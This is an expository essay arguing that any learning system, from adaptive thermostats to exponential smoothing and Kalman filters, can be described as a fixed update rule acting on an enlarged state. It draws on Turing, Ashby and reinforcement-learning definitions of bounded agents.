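# Is Every Learning System a Fixed Rule? The State-Space Argument and the Distinctions That Survive It

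## States, rules and policies

A shop's reorder program alerts a buyer when the stock of an item falls to a threshold, the order point. A manager could set the order point once and keep it. The system in IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual for distributors, instead forecasts how fast each item sells, typically once or twice a month, and sets the order point from the forecast, so the order point is "not fixed but variable". *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages* (Winters, 1960) gave a forecasting method that takes little enough computation to run on thousands of products. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest sales and the previous forecast. If the latest sales have a weight of one quarter, a forecast of 100 followed by sales of 140 gives a new forecast of 110. SAP's *Constant Model with First-Order Exponential Smoothing* documents the same calculation for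 users of the company's business software.

Such a program both follows a fixed rule and learns. Its arithmetic could be done by hand, and its formula stays the same all year. But after a year of brisk trade, it orders at a level that nobody typed in, and copies in two shops will order differently because their customers bought differently. The argument that every learner is a fixed rule starts from cases like this one and counts whatever the system has learned as part of its internal state.

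Claims about risk, responsibility and regulation often depend on the assumption that learning systems differ in kind from fixed-rule automation. If one small program can be both, those claims need a more precise distinction than the word "learning" provides.

The terms for making such a distinction come mostly from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with systems that improve through trial and reward. An example with two thermostats is enough to introduce them.

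### A thermostat with a fixed set-point

The first thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its set-point of 20 degrees, and off otherwise. Its *input* at each step is a temperature reading, and its *output* is "on" or "off". Researchers in reinforcement learning call these the observation and the action, and they call anything that turns observations into actions an agent. The *history* is the full, ordered record of what the system has received and done so far.

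A system's sensors determine what counts as its input. This thermostat never registers many of the signals in a house, such as footsteps and open windows. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) models this limitation as a fixed mapping from all the signals an observer could pick up to the smaller set that reaches the agent.

A *policy* is a mapping from what a system receives to what it does. "On below 20, off otherwise" is a complete policy. The number 20 is a *parameter*, a quantity that the description of the behaviour treats as constant. A description of tonight's behaviour can treat 20 as constant even if somebody turns the dial tomorrow.

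The *state* is everything a system carries from one step to the next that can affect what it does. The thermostat described so far carries nothing, so the same reading always produces the same output. Many real thermostats have a simple state. To keep the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds around 20 degrees, a designer can have the heating start below 19.5, stop above 20.5, and stay as it was in between. The output at exactly 20 degrees then depends on the thermostat's state, which is whether the heating was already on or off.

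Two functions describe the thermostat. The *update rule* takes the current state and the new input and gives the next state. Here the next state is "on" if the reading is below 19.5, "off" if it is above 20.5, and unchanged otherwise. The *output rule* takes the state and, in some designs, the latest input, and gives the output. Here it only passes the stored "on" or "off" to the boiler. Hardly anyone would say that this thermostat learns, although its memory changes, so a changing state is evidently not enough to make a system a learner.

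### A thermostat that adjusts to its occupants

The second thermostat changes its set-point when people correct it. The best-known product of this kind is the Nest. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), an interview study of 23 people who lived with a Nest, describes it as using machine learning. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the current model revises a whole schedule of temperatures and also uses motion sensing and the location of the occupants' phones. A much simpler device shows the structure better.

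Suppose that once a day the thermostat receives a temperature reading $y_t$ and a correction $c_t$, the number of degrees by which the occupants have turned the dial up or down that day, with zero for no change. It moves its set-point $s$ by a quarter of the correction:

$s_t = s_{t-1} + c_t/4$

Then it turns the heating on if $y_t$ is below $s_t$. The first equation is the update rule and the comparison is the output rule. Four days starting from 20 degrees might go like this.

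| Day | Reading | Correction | New set-point | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20.3 | +2 | 20.5 | on |
| Tuesday | 20.6 | 0 | 20.5 | off |
| Wednesday | 20.6 | +1 | 20.75 | on |
| Thursday | 20.6 | −1 | 20.5 | off |

The room is equally warm on Tuesday and Wednesday, but the output differs because the occupants did something in between. The number 20, a parameter of the first thermostat, is part of the second thermostat's state. We can still treat the set-point as a fixed parameter when describing a single evening, but not when describing the whole winter. The quarter in the update rule is a parameter on either time scale because nothing in the device ever changes it.

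Control engineers have long built systems on this plan. In *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, Bernhardsson and Åström draw the general scheme as an ordinary feedback loop that runs the machinery and a second loop that adjusts the first loop's parameters. For one design, called dual control, they use a "hyperstate", a joint probability distribution over the states and parameters.

The Nest thermostat illustrates the difference between a state and the rule that updates it. An owner whose routine has changed can reset the device's learning. According to Google, this erases the learned temperature preferences, and the thermostat continues to learn afterwards. The preferences are part of the state, and the reset leaves the update rule in place.

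An unchanging update rule can produce what looks like a change in how a system learns. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, earlier Nest models at first worked every adjustment into the schedule, but once the initial learning was over, an adjustment had to recur on more than one day to have any effect. A designer could get this behaviour from a single fixed rule by storing a count of past adjustments as part of the state. The rule would adopt a correction if the count was low and wait for a second one if it was high.

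### From states to histories and back

A description in terms of states names the device's internal parts. Another kind of description leaves them out and records only which histories lead to which outputs. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define an agent this way, as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and note that the definition ignores every mechanism that might produce the behaviour. Such a function is called a *history-based policy*, which may use the whole past.

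For the second thermostat, the passage from states to histories takes one line of algebra. Wednesday's set-point is Tuesday's plus a quarter of Wednesday's correction, Tuesday's is Monday's plus a quarter of Tuesday's, and so on back to the starting value. Substituting each equation into the one after it gives

$s_t = 20 + (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_t)/4$

and the behaviour becomes: turn the heating on if today's reading is below 20 plus a quarter of the sum of all corrections so far. On Thursday the corrections add up to 2, a quarter of that is 0.5, and the threshold is 20.5, as in the table. The new sentence mentions no stored set-point and no updating. It holds on the first day and on the thousandth.

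The substitution works for any update rule. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, do it in general form for controllers that see only part of the system they control. Their agent computes an initial state from its first observation, $Z_1 = \phi_0(Y_1)$, and each later state from the previous state, the new observation and the last action, $Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, Y_{t+1}, A_t)$. The second state is therefore $\phi(\phi_0(Y_1), Y_2, A_1)$, which depends only on observations and actions. Repeating the substitution expresses every later state as a function of the history alone. Sinha and Mahajan call this a history compression function, and the name fits because many different histories usually end in the same state. For example, corrections of +2 and −1 leave the thermostat in the same state as a single correction of +1.

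The reverse conversion is even easier. Abel and colleagues observe that any history-based policy can be described in terms of states by treating the whole history as the state. The update rule then appends the latest event to the history, and the output rule looks up what to do. Because this compresses nothing, the memory required grows without limit.

Every system with a state and an update rule has an equivalent history-based policy, but some history-based policies have no equivalent with a finite state. Suppose a thermostat is to heat only on days when the numbers of upward and downward corrections since installation are equal. This policy is a well-defined function of the history, but a device with a fixed, finite number of states cannot follow it forever, because the difference between the two counts can grow larger than any number the device can store.

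The choice of description also affects whether people are likely to say that a policy has changed. If "the policy" of the second thermostat means its response to today's reading, the policy changes from "on below 20.5" on Monday to "on below 20.75" on Wednesday. If it means the mapping from histories, the policy is the same on both days. Much confusion about learning systems comes from mixing up these two meanings, and authors who need both tend to add notation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) first defines an agent as a mapping from histories to action probabilities. To describe adaptation, it then gives the agent an internal parameter with its own update rule, $\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(\theta_t, D_t)$, where $D_t$ is data drawn from the history. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines policies only over histories and goals. It notes that this excludes nothing, since a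 policy that depends only on present conditions is a history-based policy that ignores the rest of the history.

### Bounded agents

Every machine that anyone has built has finite memory, and Abel and colleagues make this the basis of a definition. A *bounded agent* is one whose behaviour can be produced by four things: a finite set of states $S$, a starting state $s_0$, an update rule $u$ and an output rule $\pi$. At each step

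$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the last action and $o_t$ the new observation, and the agent then acts with the probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. They call $\pi$ the agent's policy. In the terms used here it is the output rule, because a policy runs all the way from what the system receives to what it does.

The second thermostat fits after two small changes. First, its set-point needs limits, say 10 and 30 degrees, and the dial has to move in whole degrees, so that the set-point takes one of 81 values a quarter of a degree apart. The simple sum of corrections then holds only as long as the set-point stays clear of the limits, but the full function of the history still exists, though it is more complicated. Second, because $\pi$ takes only the state as input, the state must also include the latest temperature reading.

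Abel and colleagues use "state" broadly, to include the agent's parameters, memory, weights and even its update rules. They grant that it may be convenient to think of an agent as computing several functions, one of which revises its policy over time, but "all of this structure can be folded in the state-update function". They say the definition covers every agent implemented up to 2023, and give as examples the learning systems DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images, and MuZero, which learned games such as chess and Go without being given the rules.

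*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) divides such a state into three parts. The situational part summarises the agent's current situation. In a simplified DQN, it consists of the last few screen images. The epistemic part holds what the agent has retained about its environment. In the DQN, it consists of the neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) and a store of recent experience used in training. In the thermostat, the latest reading is situational and the set-point is epistemic. The algorithmic part holds leftovers of the agent's own computation, such as an earlier random choice that is still in force. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes agents as a fixed system working on a retained state that may include programs and unfinished computations as well as data and learned parameters.

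Abel and colleagues note that their update rule is deterministic and therefore less expressive than one that can make random choices, so their claim covers only agents without access to random bits. This restriction matters less than it may seem, because ordinary software computes its "random" numbers by applying a formula to a stored seed, and the seed can be included in the state. For genuine randomness, Lu and colleagues add a random draw to the update rule's inputs, and the rule itself stays the same from step to step.

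Systems that behave identically can have different states. The thermostat above stores one of 81 set-points and, if its sensor reads from 0 to 40 degrees in tenths, one of 401 readings, which gives 32,481 possible states. Another design could compare each reading with the set-point during the update and store only the set-point and the result, on or off. It would have 162 states, and an occupant could not tell the two devices apart. Even two systems with the same memory can update it by different mechanisms and still behave identically, and *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines an equivalence between deterministic agents of this kind. Under a definition of learning that referred to the contents of the state, one device could therefore count as learning and another not, even if they behaved identically. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023)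 instead defines learning by behaviour, as a search through a chosen set of simpler agents.

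## The argument that every learner is a fixed rule

A thermostat that adjusts to its occupants may use one temperature threshold on Monday and another on Wednesday, yet a single formula describes its behavior all winter. The state-space argument extends this observation to every system that learns.

### The four premises

Let $x_t$ be the system's ordinary state at step $t$, $p_t$ the parameters that learning changes, $y_t$ the input and $a_t$ the output.

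1. At any moment the system acts by some policy with parameters $p_t$. Its output is $a_t = g(x_t, y_t; p_t)$, and its next ordinary state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t; p_t)$.
2. Learning changes the parameters as a function of the parameters, the ordinary state and the input: $p_{t+1} = L(p_t, x_t, y_t)$.
3. The pair $z_t = (x_t, p_t)$ therefore has an update rule of its own, $z_{t+1} = F(z_t, y_t)$, where $F(z, y) = (f(x, y; p),\ L(p, x, y))$.
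4. $F$ does not change.

So the learner is a fixed update rule acting on an enlarged state. The third premise only writes two equations as one. The other three are claims about the system, and each could be false.

The self-adjusting thermostat, with a half-degree margin on either side of its set-point, illustrates $F$. Its ordinary state $x$ is whether the heating is on or off, and its parameter $p$ is the set-point. The heating responds first, then the set-point moves by a quarter of the correction, as before. Here are four rows of $F$.

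| Heating and set-point now | Reading and correction | Heating and set-point next |
|---|---|---|
| on, 20 | 20.8, 0 | off, 20 |
| on, 20 | 20.3, +2 | on, 20.5 |
| on, 20.5 | 20.8, 0 | on, 20.5 |
| on, 20.5 | 21.2, −1 | off, 20.25 |

A reading of 20.8 stops the heating on one day and leaves it running on another. In the table these are two rows of the same rule, and no row changes during the winter. Someone who watches only the thermometer and the boiler may still conclude that the rule has changed.

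The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines the formal condition that the pair meets, which is closure. A transformation is closed if it can act again on whatever it produces. Ashby compares an unclosed one to a machine that "takes one step and then jams". The function $f$ is not closed, because it needs both an $x$ and a $p$ but produces only a new $x$. $F$ produces both, so it can run for as long as inputs arrive.

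The line between $x$ and $p$ can go anywhere. Some learners have no neat list of parameters. For example, a program might keep every past case and copy the answer from the most similar one. Its $p$ is then the whole collection of cases.

### When the learning rule is itself learned

The function $L$ describes one way of learning, but a system might also learn how to learn. Suppose the thermostat's designer replaces the fixed quarter with an adjustable fraction $q_t$, so that the set-point moves by $q_t c_t$, where $c_t$ is the correction. If the occupants turn the dial up and then down again, the thermostat has probably overshot, so the designer has it halve the fraction whenever a correction goes in the opposite direction from the last one. Now $L$ seems to change over the winter, which would make premise 4 false.

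The reply is to put $q$ into the state as well. The device also has to remember the direction of the last correction, $d$, so the enlarged state becomes $(x, p, q, d)$. A new $F$ updates all four, and the halving is now the constant. A designer could make that adjustable too, at the price of one more stored quantity and one more rule to govern it. With $n$ levels of parameters, each level changes under the influence of the one above:

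$p^{(k)}_{t+1} = L_k(p^{(k)}_t,\ p^{(k+1)}_t,\ x_t,\ y_t)$ for $k < n$

The top level has a rule $L_n$ with no adjustable parameters above it. A device with finitely many parts must have such a level if its parameters form a ladder.

The levels need not form a hierarchy. In some systems $p$ affects how $q$ changes and $q$ affects how $p$ changes, so there is no top level. The argument still works, because $F$ computes all the next values together from all the present ones. The regress ends at this joint rule, which nothing inside the system changes.

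A rule might also change with time alone, as when a thermostat learns quickly in its first month and slowly afterwards. If the rule at step $t$ is $F_t$, adding a clock to the state gives a single rule that takes $(z, t)$ to $(F_t(z, y), t+1)$. This works for any sequence of rules, which is one reason critics call the argument trivial.

### Turing's rules of "ephemeral validity"

Alan Turing raised the same puzzle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. A machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever its history, so he asked how those rules could change at all. He accepted that in this sense the rules are "quite time-invariant". He answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity".

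His sketch of one possible child machine contains both kinds of rule. Its memory holds propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. Some of them are imperatives, and the builder makes the machine carry out any imperative as soon as it counts as well established. Suppose the teacher says, "Do your homework now." If the machine's memory already contains the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, the machine can derive the imperative, and it then starts the homework. The link between "well established" and action is built into the machine, so it remains even if the homework imperative is gone next week.

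Turing also wanted imperatives about reasoning, such as one against using a method when another has proved quicker. He expected the machine to produce some of these itself, by scientific induction. Such an imperative is a learned rule that guides later reasoning, and it is stored in memory with the rest. Turing describes another such imperative as "expressed within the systems, not forming part of the rules of the system".

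*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) uses "rule" in a sense close to Turing's changeable kind, to mean any functional structure that constrains a class of operations and that some process can transform. A change of state under $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ is not enough for self-modification, because the law stays the same "in the chosen description". Identifying a changed rule requires picking out a relatively stable component and distinguishing its changes from ordinary changes of state. A component can be stable over one period and change over a longer one, as the thermostat's set-point does over an evening and a winter. In this sense the thermostat changes one of its rules, which is compatible with a fixed $F$.

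Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. Perhaps he was thinking of how statutes change while the Constitution remains in place. But the Constitution also includes a procedure for amending it, which makes it resemble a program that can rewrite itself.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Premise 4 holds even for a self-rewriting program, which seems to change its own rule. Turing's description of a digital computer shows why. The computer has a store, an executive unit that performs single operations such as addition, and a control that makes sure the machine obeys its instructions in the right order. The store holds both the numbers for the calculation and the table of instructions, which is also written as numbers.

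In Turing's example of the code, the number 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result in 4302". The first four digits and the next four are addresses, and the final 17 stands for this kind of addition. Suppose that this instruction is stored in position 5000 and that position 7000 holds the number 100. The instruction 7000500017 then adds 100 to the contents of position 5000, which become 6809430317. The program has used ordinary addition to change one of its own instructions, which now puts its result in position 4303 instead of 4302.

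The control is unchanged. It still reads ten digits as two addresses and an operation, and it would have treated the new instruction the same way if a programmer had typed it in. The program is therefore part of $z$, and the control and executive unit together give $F$.

Modern software usually has more layers. A script may edit its own text, which an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) then executes. If the script can also edit the interpreter, the interpreter is part of the state, and the fixed rule is the processor's rule for executing the interpreter. The layers end at the circuits, just as the ladder of learning rules ended at a rule without adjustable parameters.

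Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, asks whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can change its predefined rules, and whether its options for change are prescribed or infinite. He leaves both questions open, but distinguishing the machine's store from its control answers them. A Turing machine cannot alter its control, the rule table, because the table defines which machine it is. But a universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description in its store, and it can rewrite that description. With unlimited storage it could write infinitely many descriptions, and the fixed table and the contents of the store determine which one it writes.

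*Dalek* (2026) takes self-rewriting further, presenting an agent machine that builds and installs its own parts and produces offspring from its own description. In one experiment the machine retired a part and rewrote it from a specification, and the next generation had the rewritten part. The machine can make changes and pass them on, but the choice of what to change still comes from outside. In the argument's terms, that choice is an input, and the machinery that carries it out is part of $F$.

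### Random choices and growing memory

Under premise 2, the next parameters are a function of the current parameters, the state and the input. A learner that makes random choices seems to violate this premise. Ordinary software, however, computes its random choices from a stored seed, so the premise holds if the seed is counted as part of the state. Turing noted that an observer can seldom tell whether a machine's choices are truly random, because a machine that reads off the digits of π may look as random as one that throws a die.

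If the randomness is genuine, the premise must be weakened so that $F$ is a fixed set of probabilities, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, y_t)$. The same $P$ applies even when a learner chooses option A half of the time at first and nine times in ten after some experience, because those two frequencies are values of a stored parameter. The conclusion is also weaker. The rule determines only the probabilities of the next state, so two copies with identical experience can end up in different states.

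Growing memory poses little problem for the argument. Turing describes a human clerk who follows fixed rules with an unlimited supply of paper, and he sees no theoretical difficulty in a computer with unlimited memory. Only a finite part of the memory is in use at any moment, and someone can add more as needed.

With unlimited memory, a device can also follow the policy that no finite device can follow forever, which is to heat only when the numbers of upward and downward corrections are equal. The device keeps a count, adds one for each upward correction, subtracts one for each downward correction, and heats only when the count is zero. This rule never changes, even though no finite table could list all its rows. The state-space argument therefore does not require the finite memory that defines a bounded agent.

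### Ashby on self-organisation

Ashby came to the question from the study of the brain. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, early writers defined a self-organising system as one that changes its basic structure as a function of its experience and environment, which comes close to a definition of a learner. Ashby (1947) reported in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* that many people denied that a machine could be both determinate and self-organising. The nervous system seemed to him to be both, a strictly determinate physical and chemical system that reorganises itself and then behaves differently. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits him with coining the term "self-organizing system" to show that the two properties are compatible.

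The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the 1947 paper in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes present states into future states. He showed that this rule can appear to change if some variables are step-functions of the others, meaning that they stay constant for a while and then jump.

A made-up system with two numbers, $x$ and $k$, shows the effect. At each step, $k$ becomes one half if $x$ is above 10 and otherwise stays the same. The system then multiplies $x$ by $k$. Starting from $x = 3$ and $k = 2$, it runs as follows.

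| Step | $x$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | ½ |
| 4 | 3 | ½ |

Someone who records only $x$ sees a doubling rule give way to a halving rule, since 6 leads to 12 the first time and to 3 the second. Recording both numbers shows that the rule never changes. This gives a practical test for missing state. If the same recorded state and input lead to different results, either the system involves chance or the record omits part of the state.

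Ashby (1962) drew the general conclusion in *Principles of the self-organizing system*. In Shalizi's summary, if the rule depends on the current state, the system has a different, unchanging rule from the one we first attributed to it. If the rule depends on an external input, the system is not organising itself, and including the input device in the system returns us to the first case. The equation $x_{t+1} = f(x_t; u_t)$ looks like a rule that changes with $u$, but if the device that produces $u$ follows $u_{t+1} = h(u_t)$, the pair $(x, u)$ has one fixed rule.

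Ashby accepted the term for the joining of separate parts, a use Berrisford quotes him as calling "perfectly straightforward". He objected to using it for a machine that changes by itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine $S$ can appear to change in this way only when it is coupled to another machine that alters it, and $S$ may then count as self-organising within the larger whole. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, adds that Ashby attributed the novelty in his own adaptive machine, the homeostat, to an upper level that randomly reset the lower one.

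The coupling fits premises 1 and 2. The machinery that acts, $f$ and $g$, corresponds to $S$, and the learning rule $L$ is the other machine. The disagreement between Ashby's two papers is also smaller than it looks, because the change he defended in 1947 happens to a part of the machine, while the constancy he insisted on in 1962 belongs to the whole.

Shalizi accepts Ashby's reasoning but doubts that it concerns what most people mean by self-organisation. According to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, he defines self-organisation as an increase in statistical complexity, which is the minimum information needed to specify the state of the system's causal architecture. Statistical complexity can rise while the update rule stays fixed, so if his definition is right, Ashby's proof does not rule out self-organisation. The same objection applies to learning, because a fixed $F$ rules out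 learning only if learning has to mean a change in $F$.

### Retraining and hardware damage

Suppose the manufacturer sends every thermostat new software that moves the set-point by a tenth of each correction instead of a quarter. This changes the learning rule, and nothing in $x$, $p$ or the day's readings accounts for the change, so Premise 2 is false of the thermostat taken alone.

One remedy is to count the download as an input. $F$ then includes the loader, the program that writes new code into memory. This is formally correct, but if the loader can replace everything, $F$ is little more than "run whatever arrives", and we can predict almost nothing about next year's behaviour from it.

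The other remedy is to widen the boundary so that the system consists of the thermostat and its engineers. Berrisford quotes Ashby's view that for a system to be self-organising "the self must be enlarged to include" some outside agent. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the physicist Heinz von Foerster went further and argued that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves.

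When the system includes people, nobody can write $F$ down, and whether it exists depends on facts about human beings. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can know and follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which apply to people whether they know them or not, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he saw no way to rule out complete laws of behaviour, because no amount of searching would justify concluding that there are none. This reasoning doesn't prove that such laws exist, either. A fixed $F$ is therefore an assumption about nature when the system includes its engineers, whereas an engineer can read $F$ from the code when the system is only the software.

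Hardware damage raises a similar difficulty inside the device. If a stray particle flips one bit in memory and turns a set-point of 20 into 28, only the state has changed. The thermostat still applies the same rule, starting from the new value, and we can treat the particle as an unplanned input. But if heat damages the adding circuit, so that a correction of 2 moves the set-point by 1 instead of 0.5, then the $F$ in the engineer's documents no longer describes the device. To restore a fixed rule, we have to add the condition of the circuits to the state and let $F$ describe how circuits wear out. Turing conceded that machines with perfectly distinct states do not strictly exist, since "everything really moves continuously", though it is often useful to treat computers that way. Premise 4 is therefore true by definition of an abstract program, but it is true of a physical computer only while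 the hardware works, or when we describe the computer at close to the level of physics.

Machines that repair themselves fall in between. In *Dalek*, one machine went through local damage, an orderly stop and a hard kill, and it rebuilt a damaged part from its stored description. Repair there means restoring a target that was set before the repair began. As long as the repairing machinery survives, damage and repair are both changes of state under one rule. In another experiment, a neighbouring machine restarted a killed one from its own ledger, and in that case the unbroken rule belongs to the group.

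### What follows and what does not

Every learner can be described by a fixed rule, provided that the state includes everything learning changes, the system's boundary includes whatever makes those changes, and the whole system follows constant laws, whether exact or probabilistic. Learning systems therefore cannot be distinguished from automation on the ground that they have no fixed rule.

Fixed rules can still behave differently, and even a single rule can lead to very different outcomes. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a transformation on sixteen states in which the system comes to rest in one state, alternates between two others, or circulates forever among three, depending on where it starts. Learners that share an update rule can likewise settle into different behavior because they started with different parameters, and different inputs can make them differ further.

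Predictability varies just as widely. Turing's simplest example of a machine with a fixed table is a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless a lever stops it. The Manchester computer was also such a machine, with about $2^{165{,}000}$ states. Anyone who had the table, the present state and the coming inputs could in principle predict either machine, but an outside observer usually has none of these for the computer. Turing wrote a program for it that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered each sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

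Systems that follow fixed rules can also differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose two learning thermostats start with a set-point of 20 degrees and move it by a quarter of each correction, but only one has an upper limit, which is 30 degrees. If a child turns the dial up by two degrees every day for forty days, the limited thermostat's set-point stops at 30, while the other's reaches 40.

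## Exponential smoothing, Kalman filters and bandit algorithms worked through

If the state-space argument is right, every learning algorithm has a state, an update rule and an output rule, and only the state changes. For exponential smoothing, Kalman filters and bandit algorithms, which shops, engineers and websites have used for decades, these parts fit on a few lines and can be run with a pocket calculator.

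### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is an adaptive heuristic, a simple rule that adjusts behaviour to past results. Suppose a bakery uses it to forecast how many loaves it will sell tomorrow. Assume for now that the bakery always bakes more than enough, so its sales equal demand.

The state is one number, the current forecast $s$. When the day's sales $y$ come in, the update rule is

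$s' = s + a(y - s)$

where the smoothing weight $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The output rule reports $s'$ as the next forecast. With $a = 1/3$ and a first forecast of 90 loaves, three days might go like this.

| Day | Forecast | Sales | Error | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 | +30 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 130 | +30 | 110 |

The forecast rises by 20 loaves, and every row applies the same function, $s' = \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}y$.

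Substituting each row into the next gives the equivalent history-based policy. The forecast of 110 is 1/3 of the third day's sales, plus 2/9 of the second day's, 4/27 of the first day's and 8/27 of the original 90. Each day's sales have two thirds of the weight of the next day's. After twenty days the original 90 has a weight of about 0.03 per cent, although nothing in the program deletes old data.

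Unlike the thermostat that only added up corrections, the forecast depends on the order of events. If the same three sales figures arrive in reverse, it ends at about 108 instead of 110.

The program never changes $a$, so someone has to choose it. With a large weight, the estimate follows real changes in demand quickly, but it also follows chance fluctuations. The Kalman filter calculates the weight from assumptions about how large each tends to be.

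### The Kalman filter for a drifting level

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the filter in 1960, in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. It estimates a quantity that nobody can observe directly from measurements that contain noise. In the bakery, the hidden quantity is the underlying level of demand, $x$. Each day's sales are the level plus noise with variance $r$, and from one day to the next the level drifts by a random amount with variance $q$:

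$y_t = x_t + v_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t$

The noise and the drift both average zero and are independent of each other.

The filter's state is a pair of numbers. One is the estimate $s$, and the other is $P$, the variance of the error in that estimate before the day's sales come in. The new estimate has the same form as in exponential smoothing, but with a weight $K$, called the gain, that can differ from day to day:

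$s' = s + K(y - s)$

To find the best gain, subtract the new estimate from the true level. The remaining error is $(1-K)(x - s) - Kv$, and its variance is

$(1-K)^2 P + K^2 r$

Setting the derivative with respect to $K$ to zero gives $(1-K)P = Kr$, and therefore

$K = \dfrac{P}{P + r}$

If the old estimate is poor compared with the measurement, $K$ is close to 1 and the filter mostly adopts the new figure. If the measurement is the poorer of the two, $K$ is close to 0. Putting this gain back into the variance gives $Pr/(P+r)$. Overnight the level drifts, which adds $q$, so the variance for the next morning is

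$P' = \dfrac{Pr}{P + r} + q$

The update rule consists of the equations for $s'$ and $P'$, and the output rule reports $s'$.

We set $q = 1$ and $r = 6$, counting loaves in tens. Daily sales then typically differ from the underlying level by about 24 loaves, and the level drifts by about 10 loaves a day. The bakery has just opened, so its first forecast of 90 loaves is little better than a guess, and we give it a variance of 30 on the same scale as $q$ and $r$. The gain has no units, so the table can give sales and estimates in single loaves.

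| Day | Variance $P$ | Gain $K$ | Sales | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.83 | 120 | 115 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 100 | 107.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 130 | 116.5 |

On the next three days the gain is 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34. We can find the limit it is approaching by setting $P' = P$. With these variances, this gives $P^2 - P - 6 = 0$, whose positive solution is $P = 3$, so the limiting gain is $3/9 = 1/3$.

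Once the filter settles, it is therefore identical to the smoother above. If the first forecast's variance had been 3 instead of 30, the filter would have produced 100, 100 and 110 from the first day.

The economist John Muth found this connection in 1960 by starting from the forecasting rule. Milton Friedman had assumed that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing, because it seemed a plausible way to use the past. Muth asked what kind of income would make it the best possible forecast. He found that income would need a permanent part that drifts at random and a transitory part that lasts a single period, as in the bakery's model. The best forecast for tomorrow is then also the best forecast for any later day, because both are estimates of the permanent part.

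A little algebra gives the general link between the settled gain and the two variances:

$\dfrac{K^2}{1 - K} = \dfrac{q}{r}$

A smoothing weight of one third corresponds to a drift variance one sixth as large as the noise variance, and a weight of one quarter corresponds to a ratio of one twelfth. A shop manager who picks one quarter out of habit has in effect assumed a ratio of one twelfth, perhaps without knowing it.

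### A gain that ignores the data

Unlike the smoother, the filter gives new figures a great deal of weight in the first days and less later, but it does not learn from the sales figures how quickly to reduce that weight. The equation for $P'$ contains only $P$, $q$ and $r$, so the columns for the variance and the gain would have been the same if the bakery had sold 10 loaves on each of the three days, or 500.

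This holds for the standard linear filter with known variances, however many quantities it tracks. A Clemson University handout, *Lecture Notes*, presents the general version as a loop in which the estimate is a list of numbers and the variance is a matrix. The loop uses the measurement only to update the estimate, not to compute the variance or the gain. Gustafsson and Hendeby note in their lecture slides, *Kalman Filter*, that an engineer can therefore compute the variance in advance. Kalman writes in his abstract that solving the equation for the variance gives the filter's coefficients "without further calculations".

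The bakery's programmer could therefore print the list of gains before opening day and remove $P$ from the program. The state would then be the estimate and the date, which serves as a clock. Once the gain has settled, the program no longer needs the date.

Because its gains are fixed in advance, the standard filter does not correct for wrong variances. Suppose the programmer mistakenly enters all the variances as if they referred to single loaves rather than tens. The ratios between them are unchanged, so the gains and the estimates are too. But the variances now imply a typical forecast error of 6 loaves on the first day, when the actual error is 30. On the third day the error is about seven times the typical size. Errors this large should be almost impossible under the filter's assumptions, but the filter keeps using the same gains.

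### Filters that adjust their gain to errors

Other designs do adjust their smoothing weight in response to their own errors. In 1967 D. W. Trigg and A. G. Leach published a version of exponential smoothing with an adaptive response rate. The program keeps two more running averages, one of the signed forecast errors ($E$) and one of their absolute values ($M$), and sets the smoothing weight to $|E|/M$. The weight approaches 1 when the errors keep the same sign, because $|E|$ is then close to $M$, and stays near zero when the errors alternate in sign, because they mostly cancel in $E$.

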